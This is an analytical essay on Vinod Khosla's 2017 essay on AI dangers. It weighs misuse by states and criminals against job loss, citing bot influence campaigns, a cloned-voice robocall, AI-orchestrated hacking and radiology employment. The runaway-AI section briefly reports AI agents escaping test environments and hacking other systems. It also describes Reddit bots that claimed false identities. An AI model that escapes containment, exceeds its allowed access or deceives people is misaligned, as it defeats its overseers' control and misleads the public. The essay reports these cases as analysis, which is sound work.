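# Vinod Khosla's 2017 Essay "AI: Scary for the Right Reasons"

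## What the essay says and how it was read

*AI: Scary for the Right Reasons* is an essay of about 1,500 words that the American venture capitalist Vinod Khosla published in September 2017. In it, he sets out which dangers of artificial intelligence deserve attention first. His top concern is the use of AI by hostile governments, criminal groups and others working against the public interest, whom he calls "bad actors". He takes job loss and inequality seriously but expects them to arrive more slowly, and he treats machines that escape human control as a remote possibility. People often remember the essay as a warning about jobs and inequality, though.

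### The author and the date

Khosla came to the United States from India in 1976 and co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982. He ran Sun for its first two years, then turned to investing, and started his own firm, Khosla Ventures, in 2004. The firm had already invested in AI when he wrote the essay. A month later, Xconomy's *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)* listed some of the firm's healthcare holdings, including Atomwise and Zebra Medical Vision, and Khosla Ventures said most of the companies had an AI component.

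Khosla made his best-known AI investment after the essay. In 2019, according to Fortune (2023), Khosla Ventures put $50 million into OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and became its first venture capital investor, with a 5% share. The deal valued OpenAI, then a nonprofit without a clear way of making money, at $1 billion. The investment was twice the size of any first cheque Khosla had written in 40 years, and he sent his investors a letter admitting how "foolhardy" it looked, according to Fortune (2026). The same article put the value of OpenAI's for-profit arm at nearly $1 trillion by April 2026. So Khosla has a great deal to gain from AI's progress, and he already had something to gain when he wrote the essay in 2017.

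The copy of the essay on Khosla Ventures' site is dated 12 September 2017, and the one on the technology site Hacker Noon is dated the following day. The text fits those dates. Khosla mentions the theft of data from the credit-reporting company Equifax, which became public on 7 September, and Vladimir Putin's remark to Russian students at the start of that month that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world" (the translation used by the Brookings Institution). An index entry for the version on the blogging platform Medium is dated 4 January 2018, but that is only the date the index picked it up.

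### The argument in order

Khosla begins with the warnings, then in the headlines, from Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking about what he calls "overlord AI's gone wrong". He grants that the scenario is "certainly worth discussing" but moves on at once, because he sees the misuse of AI as a larger danger that will arrive sooner, "long before AI goes uncontrollable or takes over jobs". Readers can easily miss that he is also placing job loss behind misuse.

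Khosla then returns to a warning he gave in 2014. He had written that growth and productivity might look very good while income disparity worsened and social mobility declined, and that AI might displace skilled workers such as radiologists sooner than truck drivers. He presents this as background, but it takes up one of the longest paragraphs in the essay.

Khosla also argues that AI will worsen the "economic war" that nations are already fighting, which he calls more threatening than nuclear war. His reason is that countries have very unequal amounts of the capital and drive to invest that they need to compete, and he names China, the United States, Brazil, Rwanda and Jordan to show the range. The mildest result he foresees is that the world's wealth gathers in a few countries. He has some sympathy for the complaint that China does not play fair in trade, but he rejects economic nationalism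 as a response. He gives no figures in this part of the essay and no mechanism beyond unequal investment.

Khosla then returns to disparity at home, where he expects the companies that develop AI to make enormous profits and labour to lose value relative to capital. He is fairly calm about this because he thinks the same abundance will pay for a remedy. Capitalism exists "by permission of democracy", he writes, so voters can correct how its gains are shared. He briefly mentions robot taxes, which firms would pay for machines that replace workers, and a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, as tools that may prove valuable. In the same sentence he sets the subject aside for "more immediate threats".

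Nearly everything after that sentence concerns misuse. Khosla starts from attacks that had already happened, such as Russian interference in American politics and the theft from Bangladesh's central bank, and argues that AI will escalate them, for instance through large numbers of automated accounts that fake public opinion. He thinks states with closed political systems stand to gain most. Google, Facebook and the universities publish their methods, and he doubts that rival governments will do the same, so he expects knowledge to flow out of the United States but not back in. Governments that care little for privacy can also gather more data to train their systems. Khosla argues that nobody will be able to check properly what these governments are doing, because software is harder to inspect than what nuclear agreements cover, and this worries him as much as the attacks themselves.

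Khosla asks whether the United States should limit investment from outside NATO in its AI companies, and whether governments should fund their own AI for national security or raise a defensive force of "white hats", hackers who work to protect systems. He admits that he has no obvious solution, and he does not believe Western societies would give up open research or privacy to keep pace. He is more confident in asking for money for countermeasures and for more public patience with AI's early faults. The essay ends with the sentence "Not taking risks here might inadvertently be the largest risk we take."

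The essay's closing call for less backlash against AI deserves some caution, because Khosla invests in the technology and gives little argument for the call beyond the threat of falling behind. Other parts of the essay go against his interests as an investor, notably the passage on the profits of AI companies and what democracies may do about them.

### How he ranks the dangers

Readers have to work out the relative importance of Khosla's points from the remarks about time scattered through the essay, because he doesn't order his paragraphs by importance.

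| Danger | When he expects it | His words |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by bad actors | Within ten years | "a strong chance of becoming a reality in the next decade" |
| Income disparity | After ten years or more | "more than a decade or more to become material" |
| A need to rethink capitalism | Much later | "may be many decades away" |
| AI beyond human control | No date | "some far off dystopian possibility" |

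The first decade, counted from publication, ends in September 2027. Khosla gives no calculation for any of these dates, and he introduces the one for disparity with "I suspect". The following month, while discussing his forecasts for medicine, he told Robert Buderi of Xconomy that he calls everything he writes "speculation, not prediction", which is a fair label for the table.

Khosla also treats two claims as one, that misuse will come sooner and that it is the "much larger danger". He has evidence for the first, since hackers and propagandists were already at work. He supports the second mostly by analogy, comparing a state with a hidden lead in AI to the United States in 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that mass displacement of workers would do more harm in the end. Khosla's reply, as far as he gives one, is that disparity leaves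 time to prepare and democracies have the tools to correct it, whereas victims of a clandestine attack have neither the time nor the tools.

His treatment of uncontrolled AI is the weakest part of the ranking. He sets it aside as "mired in uncertainties and what ifs", but an event whose date nobody knows is not thereby a distant one. His own view of it has also shifted. In 2015, as Fortune (2015) reported, he called Musk's concern "valid" and "probably more manageable than he might intimate", and said that the gene-editing technique CRISPR had "equally scary potential". The essay, with its "certainly worth discussing", keeps roughly to that position. By December 2023 he was telling a conference audience that the risk of a sentient AI killing people was "not worthy of conversation", and that China was a greater one by "orders of magnitude", according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI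 Investor Vinod Khosla Says China Is More Likely To Kill Us…*

By then Khosla's firm had invested in OpenAI. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Khosla had written in The Information that the directors' misapplied "religion" of effective altruism could have set back AI's benefits. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about uncontrolled AI. A note with the article disclosed his firm's investment. This doesn't prove that money changed his mind, since he had ranked hostile states above runaway machines as a danger two years before the investment. But his later dismissal of the risk from runaway machines goes well beyond anything he argued in 2017.

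### Why the common summary is wrong

"AI: Scary for the Right Reasons" puts misuse of AI ahead of job loss in its opening paragraph. The closing paragraph names worsening cyber security, together with the difficulty of verification, as the biggest concern of the next decade, and adds that AI "will be much more than an economic, business, or competition issue". Short summaries usually say that Khosla sees the real danger of AI as economic, but he writes that "disparity is far from the worst problems AI might cause".

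The mistake is easy to understand, since three of the essay's eight paragraphs deal with jobs, the wealth of nations and disparity, and all three come in the first half. Khosla's phrase "economic war" adds to the confusion, because he uses it for a contest between states that ranges from trade and investment to espionage and sabotage. He calls AI an "economic war weapon" in his comparison with Hiroshima. One economic danger, the concentration of power in a few nations, is near the top of his list, but inequality between people within a country is not.

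In the summer of 2017, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, quarrelled in public over whether AI threatened humanity, and other commentators wrote that both had missed the point. Blaise Zerega, the editor in chief of the technology site VentureBeat, wrote that the imminent danger was the loss of jobs, not a future of "robot overlords". Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg Are Arguing About AI* argued that the danger would always come from how people used the technology, as with nuclear fusion. Khosla's essay makes this second argument, including the nuclear comparison, but over time readers have tended to associate it with the argument about jobs.

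So Khosla's central claim was already in circulation when he made it. He also draws too sharp a contrast with Musk. In July 2017 Musk had spoken of job loss too, and had described how AI could start a war with fake news, spoofed email accounts and fake press releases (Fortune, 2017). Early that September Musk expressed a fear close to Khosla's own, tweeting that governments competing for superiority in AI would be the "most likely cause" of a third world war (quoted in Rivett, 2020, *Google's Head of AI criticises Elon Musk's 'AI apocalypse soundbites'*).

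Musk and Khosla differ on who does the harm and what to do about it. In Musk's July example, the AI acts against people because it has acquired an incentive to do so, while in Khosla's examples a government or a gang uses AI against people. Musk wanted regulators who could make every developer pause until the work was safe. Khosla thought that hostile states would not pause, so he wanted the West to spend more and tolerate more risk.

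### Reception

Few people answered the essay directly. The one substantial response was an interview with Khosla by the economist Ajay Agrawal, published in January 2020 in Rotman Management, the magazine of the University of Toronto's business school. Agrawal opened with the essay's sentence on income disparity and turned to the misuse of AI only late in the interview.

The two had a history that helps to explain this. On 13 September 2017, the day the essay appeared on Hacker Noon, Khosla was in Toronto to give the lunchtime presentation at a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. Agrawal was one of the conference's three organisers. The conference programme, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists sessions on productivity, trade, privacy, income distribution and the replacement of workers, but none on security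 or hostile states. Khosla Ventures' *Economics of AI Workshop*, a page on the talk, describes the talk's subject as the "large structural changes" that AI will bring across industries.

Khosla himself helped establish the economic reading of the essay. When Buderi of Xconomy asked him that autumn what AI would mean for work, he returned to the Toronto talk. He said economists always answer that more education will protect employment, and that he had told them this might no longer hold once machines had better judgment than people. He did not mention misuse, but that means little because the question was about jobs. Still, interviewers came to him for this argument, and economists could test it with their own methods, while they had no comparable way to examine his claims about clandestine state power.

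Agrawal's choice of opening was therefore natural, and he took the sentence from Khosla's own text. But it reverses the essay's order. The Rotman interview starts with inequality, and readers have to get most of the way through it to find the danger that Khosla had put ahead of inequality.

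## The danger it puts first: AI used by hostile governments and criminals

The case for putting misuse first rests on four claims: that AI makes existing attacks cheaper and larger, that outsiders cannot verify what a government does with it, that technology flows out of the United States but not back in, and that governments that care little about privacy get more data. If all four are true, a hostile government could build a large lead that nobody else can see, which is why Khosla makes the comparison with 1945.

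The first claim does not depend on the others, because better tools let criminals and propagandists do more damage whichever country is ahead. Khosla illustrates it with scenarios about online debate, political phone calls and hacking, and something similar to each has since happened.

### Bots in online debate

In the first scenario, someone takes a software agent that has learned to navigate thousands of websites and tunes it to push an agenda. Khosla had in mind Universe, a training platform that OpenAI had released the previous December. He feared a "locust of intelligent bot trolls" that could "destroy the very notion of public opinion".

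Such campaigns appeared about nine years after the essay. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had deployed hundreds of AI agents on social media. The agents opened fake accounts by themselves, filled them with false posts about politics and coordinated the message, though the reporters called the campaigns crude. The operators used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and had mostly switched off the safeguards.

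One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, bought 10,000 social media accounts, of which about 1,000 worked, according to The Jerusalem Post's report on the investigation. Its bots posted for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an election. A co-founder denied that the firm runs influence campaigns, called the work defensive research, and said the bots had not been very successful at boosting engagement. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank. The Iranian operation also posted comments in bulk.

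It is harder to establish whether such accounts change anyone's mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran more than 30 AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments. For each post, the system wrote sixteen candidate replies and an AI judge chose one to publish. In 43% of the comments, the accounts claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal experience. The Zurich researchers told the forum's moderators only after they had finished, and Reddit then banned the accounts. Some users had credited the bots with changing their view, but this is evidence only of what they said in the thread.

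Controlled experiments provide firmer evidence. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults, some of whom talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot that urged them to sign a real petition. These participants were more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Most of the effect came from people who already supported the cause. The researchers paid people to take part, and they warn that this level of attention may be hard to get otherwise.

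At a conference in December 2023, Khosla described a more personal version of his first scenario, in which China uses thousands of bots to influence individual voters. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) provides some evidence against that version. The study tested 19 models on 707 political issues and found that training and prompting a model to persuade had more effect than tailoring its arguments to the person. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

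Propaganda can work without changing minds, however. In the interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University explained how they had followed 11 false stories that a Russian campaign spread about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. One claimed that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Nobody had been mentioning Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the researchers could measure the story's reach by counting posts that did. On average, a story accounted for about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared. Linvill argued that policymakers may mistake such talk for what people believe.

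This comes closer to Khosla's fear than any of the persuasion experiments, because it distorts the signs politicians use to judge public opinion. But the Russians relied on human influencers to spread these stories. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that swarms of AI agents could fabricate a consensus efficiently, though they say the ultimate impact is "not predetermined".

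Khosla did not foresee that chatbots themselves might spread propaganda. In October 2026, a video, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who asked a chatbot about the rumour could have been told it was true.

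None of this amounts to destroying public opinion. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the number and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

### A cloned voice in New Hampshire

In Khosla's second scenario, a "bot army" pesters members of Congress for harmful policy changes through phone calls, each in a different synthetic voice. The best-known case since then used a single famous voice to call many voters. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, residents began receiving calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The state's attorney general estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls.

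Steve Kramer, an American political consultant who had been working for one of Biden's rivals, arranged the calls. He paid a magician $150 to make the recording, and later said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

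Biden easily won the primary on write-in votes. The case shows that the tool Khosla described was cheap and usable within seven years of the essay, but it did not involve a hostile state or large numbers of fake constituents.

### AI-assisted hacking

Events have come closest to Khosla's forecast in hacking. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, detected suspicious activity, which it attributed with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. It also made mistakes, such as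 inventing login details and presenting public information as secret.

A year later the pattern had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) noted that people now often supervised while the AI carried out large parts of an attack. One Russian-aligned espionage campaign targeted more than 20 organisations. Ordinary criminals use the tools too. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that, of 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, 67.3% had used AI to write malware.

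CyberScoop also concluded from the September report that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. That fits Khosla's warning about criminals but is harder to reconcile with his larger claim that AI would give dictators "massively amplified clandestine power", because governments lose part of their advantage if AI helps amateurs most. Nearly all these figures come from one company, though, which sees only the misuse of its own models and has an interest in presenting them as good tools for defence.

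Defenders have also benefited from AI. In August 2026, the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to help find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Weeks later, a team at Google's Wiz, also using AI, independently found the same flaw and a second one, *PHP2Shell* reports (Constantin, 2026). PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, after two days in which many sites went offline as a precaution.

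Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the fixes largely averted a wave of mass hacking. He also qualifies the headlines about AI finding the flaws first, because researchers had found several PHP bugs in 2024. Nobody could exploit them then, so they stayed in the code until Calif's team used AI to develop working attacks. Calif thought its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

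### Which way the technology flowed

Khosla's other claims, about who gains most from all this, have held up less well. He expected Western laboratories to go on publishing while rival states kept their work to themselves. By 2026 Chinese firms were releasing the leading open-weight models, and the leading American laboratories kept their best models closed. Airbnb and DoorDash are among the American companies that have adopted Chinese models, according to a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The Record's article on the report that November, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, listed low cost and easy customisation among the reasons. The chairmen call the adoption of Chinese models a security risk, whereas Khosla worried about Western technology reaching rival states.

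Technology also still goes out through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which Khosla did not mention. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic made a similar charge two days later and named DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. A laboratory does not prevent distillation by ceasing to publish papers, because anyone who can use a model can collect its answers.

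Khosla could reply that his claim was never about companies' products, and that nobody outside the Chinese state knows what it keeps for itself. That is fair, but such secrecy makes his claim very hard to test. Judging by the public evidence, technology flows in both directions.

The claim about data is half right, since governments do use AI to exploit what they collect. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a consultant to Mali's security authorities who built a system that compiles dossiers on people from mobile operators' data. In China, a religious affairs intelligence office replaced "many teams of analysts" with a single office, where an AI assistant produces thousands of investigations a month. Both used Claude, an American model. Khosla argued that weak privacy would make such states' own AI better, but the strongest public models in 2026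 are still American. Phone records that help a government watch its citizens probably do little to teach a model to reason or write code.

The comparison with 1945 therefore looks weak. The United States was the only country with a nuclear bomb for four years, until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones, and hackers, small firms and defenders can all use them. Khosla acknowledged that AI might be less "binary" than the bomb, and so far he has been right.

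### His remedies

Khosla poses most of the essay's remedies as questions, and some hold up better than others. A limit on investors from outside NATO would shut out Japan and Australia along with China, and it would not prevent distillation or the downloading of models. His second idea was that governments should invest in their own AI, but he has since argued against something close to it. He said in an interview that governments are too slow for the task and cannot match the salaries of good engineers (Albergotti, 2024, *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact*).

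After the PHP episode, the "white hats" look like the best of his suggestions, though private companies have done much of the work. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber programme for defenders who lack resources. One advantage of a public force is that a company selling AI would not decide which defenders get help.

### From open publishing to the Manhattan Project

In 2017 Khosla saw open research as a weakness in the contest with China, but he also listed it among the "safeguards" that Western societies would not give up. By 2024 he wanted to give up some of it, which became public in a dispute that began on 2 March 2024, when he defended OpenAI against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Marc Andreessen, another prominent venture capitalist, accused him of "lobbying to ban open source". Khosla answered, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen,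 and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reports that he also called AI more serious for national security and said the United States was in a "tech economic war" with China.

Andreessen first took the Manhattan Project analogy literally. The project had armed guards and strict vetting, he wrote, while OpenAI had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and he assumed that China was already downloading everything. He then dismissed the exercise as absurd, writing "AI isn't nukes, it's math." His point about security is persuasive, because keeping a model closed protects little if spies can copy it. Khosla partly accepted the point and called for government help in protecting the most advanced systems. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that people were invoking military and economic security to lobby for limits on open-source AI.

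Khosla had an obvious interest in the outcome because he held a stake in OpenAI, which sells access to closed models. But Garfinkle (2024), in *Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla are tussling over a future*, pointed out that Andreessen's firm also held OpenAI shares, so financial interest alone does not explain who took which side. That October, Khosla told Albergotti that he would bar the open release of state-of-the-art models only, a narrower position than the slogan. He thought a data centre in the Gulf was "probably fine", but he would not send technology still in development there.

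The campaigns of 2026 weaken the case for such a ban, because their operators used Chinese models that no American rule could have kept from them. But the campaigns also support part of his reasoning, because Anthropic could spot people misusing Claude and close their accounts, and no company can do that to someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers.

### Runaway AI, China and treaties

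As China grew more important in Khosla's thinking, his view of uncontrolled AI shifted back and forth. In December 2023 he dismissed the risk, putting it at about that of an asteroid killing everyone (Robison, 2023, *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*). Yet in a September 2024 essay, he described runaway AI as "probably the most significant threat AI poses" and one "we must take seriously". He asked for much more safety research, and for off switches once researchers had tested them. But in the same essay he also called the risk small, and wrote of the race with China that "falling behind is by far the largest danger that scares me".

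Khosla may mean that runaway AI would be the worst outcome but an unlikely one. He gives no probability, though, and his asteroid comparison doesn't help estimate one. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from craters and tracked orbits, but nobody has a comparable record for machines more capable than people. Khosla is also inconsistent about comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Six months after the Manhattan Project tweet, he wrote that the analogy between the two as existential risks was "somewhat misplaced".

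Many researchers think loss of control is as urgent as misuse. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and OpenAI's Sam Altman signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On this view, winning the race is no protection if the winner cannot control the AI it has built, and racing leaves less time to learn how.

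Khosla answers that there will be many AIs, which are unlikely to all turn on humanity at once, and he cites LeCun's view that current systems lack the means for autonomy. LeCun's view quickly became outdated. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. These incidents were small losses of control, far short of extinction.

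Bengio also wants international cooperation to regulate AI. Khosla dismisses this with his old argument about verification, calling treaties "pointless" because nobody can verify how a country uses AI, whereas the use of a nuclear or biological weapon is obvious. But nuclear inspectors check for violations before a weapon is used, by looking at how much material a country holds and what its plants produce. Supporters of AI agreements propose something similar. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that the chips could also store occasional snapshots of a model in training, which inspectors would compare with the developer's account.

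Such a scheme would need the cooperation of chip makers and of the governments under inspection. It would also cover large training runs, not later uses of a finished model, so it could not have stopped the bot campaigns of 2026. Investigators did trace those campaigns, but only after they had begun. Khosla's argument therefore holds fairly well for the misuse he wrote about in 2017, but much less well for an agreement to limit the training of the most powerful models.

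## Its argument about job loss and inequality

Khosla could cover jobs in a paragraph in 2017 because he had already made the case at length in his 2014 essay *The Next Technology Revolution Will Drive Abundance And Income Disparity*.

### The reasoning of 2014

Khosla argues that earlier machines amplified human skill. Better tools let workers produce more per hour, which gave employers a reason to pay them, and education taught people to use the next tool. Machine learning may break this pattern because it could exceed human judgment instead of adding to it. Once software makes better decisions than a trained person, there may be "little for humans to augment or amplify".

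Khosla argues that, with AI, employers would need fewer people and could pay those who remain less. Labour would lose value relative to capital, and even more relative to ideas and technology. Retraining would no longer help, because the software would keep improving at workers' new jobs too. He expects the top 10 to 20% of any profession to keep doing well, and asks what happens to everyone else.

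Meanwhile output would grow and goods would get cheaper, so the economy would look healthy. People might live better than before even as income disparity widened. But Khosla thinks that disparity "beyond a certain point will lead to social unrest". He doesn't say where that point lies, or why disparity would cause unrest among people whose living standards were rising.

Khosla also gets his main statistic, the Gini coefficient, backwards. He writes that productivity may raise average incomes while reducing median incomes and the Gini coefficient. But the coefficient rises as inequality worsens, from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. The rest of the essay makes his meaning clear enough, so the slip doesn't harm the argument.

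In his 2014 essay, Khosla listed farm workers, taxi drivers, legal researchers and radiologists as at risk, without saying who would be displaced first, and thought machines might come to surpass people even at emotion and empathy. By 2017 he thought radiologists and oncologists would be displaced before truck drivers. He also suggested that emotional labour might be the last kind of work left to humans, and so wanted medical schools to teach interpersonal skills.

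National Review, the American conservative magazine, published a response accepting nearly all of this. Its writer combined Khosla's argument with the economist Tyler Cowen's view that people who work well with intelligent machines will get much richer, while most ordinary jobs will disappear or see their pay fall towards subsistence level. The writer thought this was already happening among lawyers, as the best were doing better than ever while most of the others faced fewer jobs and lower pay.

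The response expressed more doubt about unrest. It repeated Cowen's speculation that screen entertainment, perhaps with the help of legal marijuana, might keep the losers quiet. It also rejected government redistribution of the kind the economist Thomas Piketty advocates, as if agreeing with Khosla, but Khosla had called redistribution probably necessary and a last resort.

### Whether this time is different

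Those who disagree with Khosla usually reply that people have predicted mass unemployment from machines for two centuries, and new jobs have always appeared. They say that expecting otherwise commits the "lump of labour" fallacy, which assumes that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. Khosla calls this the economists' view, although the two people he argues with most, Marc Andreessen and Steven Rattner, are both investors.

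Khosla reports Rattner's argument that wages can't rise unless productivity does. Rattner says technology has contributed to inequality by requiring more specialised training, so the country should provide that training and support those who cannot use it. Andreessen asks readers to imagine machines giving everyone free housing, food and health care. In that world, nobody would have a job in those fields, and everyone would live better than kings once did.

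Khosla concedes more here than his reputation suggests. He suspects his opponents are right that human wants are endless, and he expects new professions to appear, pointing out that nobody produced films before the film camera. He also thinks Andreessen's utopia is eventually possible, but he doubts that everyone will share in it. He calculates that someone earning $40,000 would earn almost $300,000 in today's money after a century of 2% annual growth. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that this person's income keeps pace with the average, which he doubts elsewhere in the essay.

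Khosla's main complaint is that economists extrapolate from past patterns without asking what caused them. If new jobs appeared because people could always do something that machines could not, the pattern should end when that stops being true. This is a good objection to anyone who relies on history alone. But Khosla also extrapolates, from a few years of progress in machine learning, and he draws many of his examples from companies his own firm had backed. In 2014 he presented his central premise, that software will surpass most people at most work, as a "what if", and he admits that "these are mere speculations".

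His numbers don't settle the matter either. He writes that researchers found 47% of 702 job functions to be at risk of automation. The figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American workers, not job functions, were in occupations at high risk. Frey and Osborne were judging what computers might become able to do, and did not try to forecast how many jobs would be lost.

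In 2017 he added a comparison with farming, which he said fell from "a majority of US employment" in 1900 to less than 2% in 2000. The second figure is about right, but the first is too high. The US Department of Agriculture puts farming's share of the workforce in 1900 at 41%, and it had last been around half in about 1880. More importantly, his opponents can use the same example, because the great majority of Americans found other work as farm jobs nearly vanished. Khosla needs to explain why that could not happen again, and the farm figures don't show this.

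Khosla does not address comparative advantage, which gives economists a better argument than history does. According to this argument, people can have work even when machines are better at everything, as long as computing power is scarce. Suppose an AI system writes legal briefs ten times as fast as a person and handles customers' calls twice as fast. If its owner has limited computing power, they do best to use it for briefs and hire people for the calls.

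It guarantees nothing about wages, however. An employer won't pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job, and Khosla now expects robots and AI agents to be available for "a few hundred dollars a month", according to *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%* (Lichtenberg, 2026). So even if the economists are right that jobs will survive, Khosla may be right about what they will pay.

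### The radiologists

Radiology is the best test of the argument, because Khosla named it and the work looks well suited to a computer. The images are digital, the tasks repeat and the answers can often be checked. Geoffrey Hinton had already singled it out in 2016, when he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do the job better within five years, or ten at most. In the Rotman interview published in 2020, Khosla said that radiologists "are toast", though he thought wide adoption was about ten years away.

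The number of active radiologists in the United States has risen by about 10% over the past ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open posts, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

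Hospitals are also training more radiologists. Residency posts rose by about a third between 2010 and 2025, to 1,449, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. In the 2026 match between medical graduates and hospitals, diagnostic radiology offered 1,241 places, 31 more than the year before. Graduates still filled 97.6% of them, down slightly from 98.4%, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026).

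The technology has meanwhile done much of what Khosla expected. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes CheXNet, a free model from 2017 that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists and takes less than a second per scan. Several companies have since released models that can detect hundreds of diseases and are faster and more accurate than radiologists in benchmark tests. American regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models.

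Mousa offers three explanations for why employers want more radiologists even as machines get so good at their work. The first is that software does worse in hospitals than in tests. Most radiology models detect one condition in one type of image, and their performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from another hospital. One radiologist described a model that misidentified surgical staples as bleeding.

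Doctors also behave differently when a computer is helping them. By 2010, about three quarters of American mammograms were checked with an early kind of detection software. A study of 43 community clinics found that those using it did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer.

Mousa's second explanation is legal and financial. American regulators set much stricter requirements for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor, and many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that no physician has signed. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that replaced its radiologists would lose that income, however good the software was.

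The third is that reading images is only part of the job. Researchers who followed staff radiologists in three hospitals in 2012 found that interpretation took 36% of the radiologists' time. The rest went on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. The figure is old, and radiologists who read scans remotely all day are probably more exposed to automation than it suggests.

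Reading scans faster can also increase demand for them. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General nearly doubled their output of CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs, because doctors ordered more scans. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Better models will probably weaken Mousa's first explanation soonest, but they don't change the payment rules. She was writing in 2025 about narrow tools, and the newer general ones are not confined to a single question. Companies are also starting to organise the work around the software. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes "AI-native" radiology practices, which existed by September 2026 and claim to make radiologists more efficient. If each radiologist can read far more scans, the number of jobs will eventually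 fall unless demand keeps growing just as fast.

Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis. Khosla's own deadline, ten years from the interview, is 2030, so his prediction has not yet been refuted, but the early signs point against it. His comparison with truck drivers could also fail. Aurora Innovation, an American company, began hauling freight in self-driving trucks between Dallas and Houston in 2025, and these deliveries don't require a physician's sign-off, as medical image analysis does.

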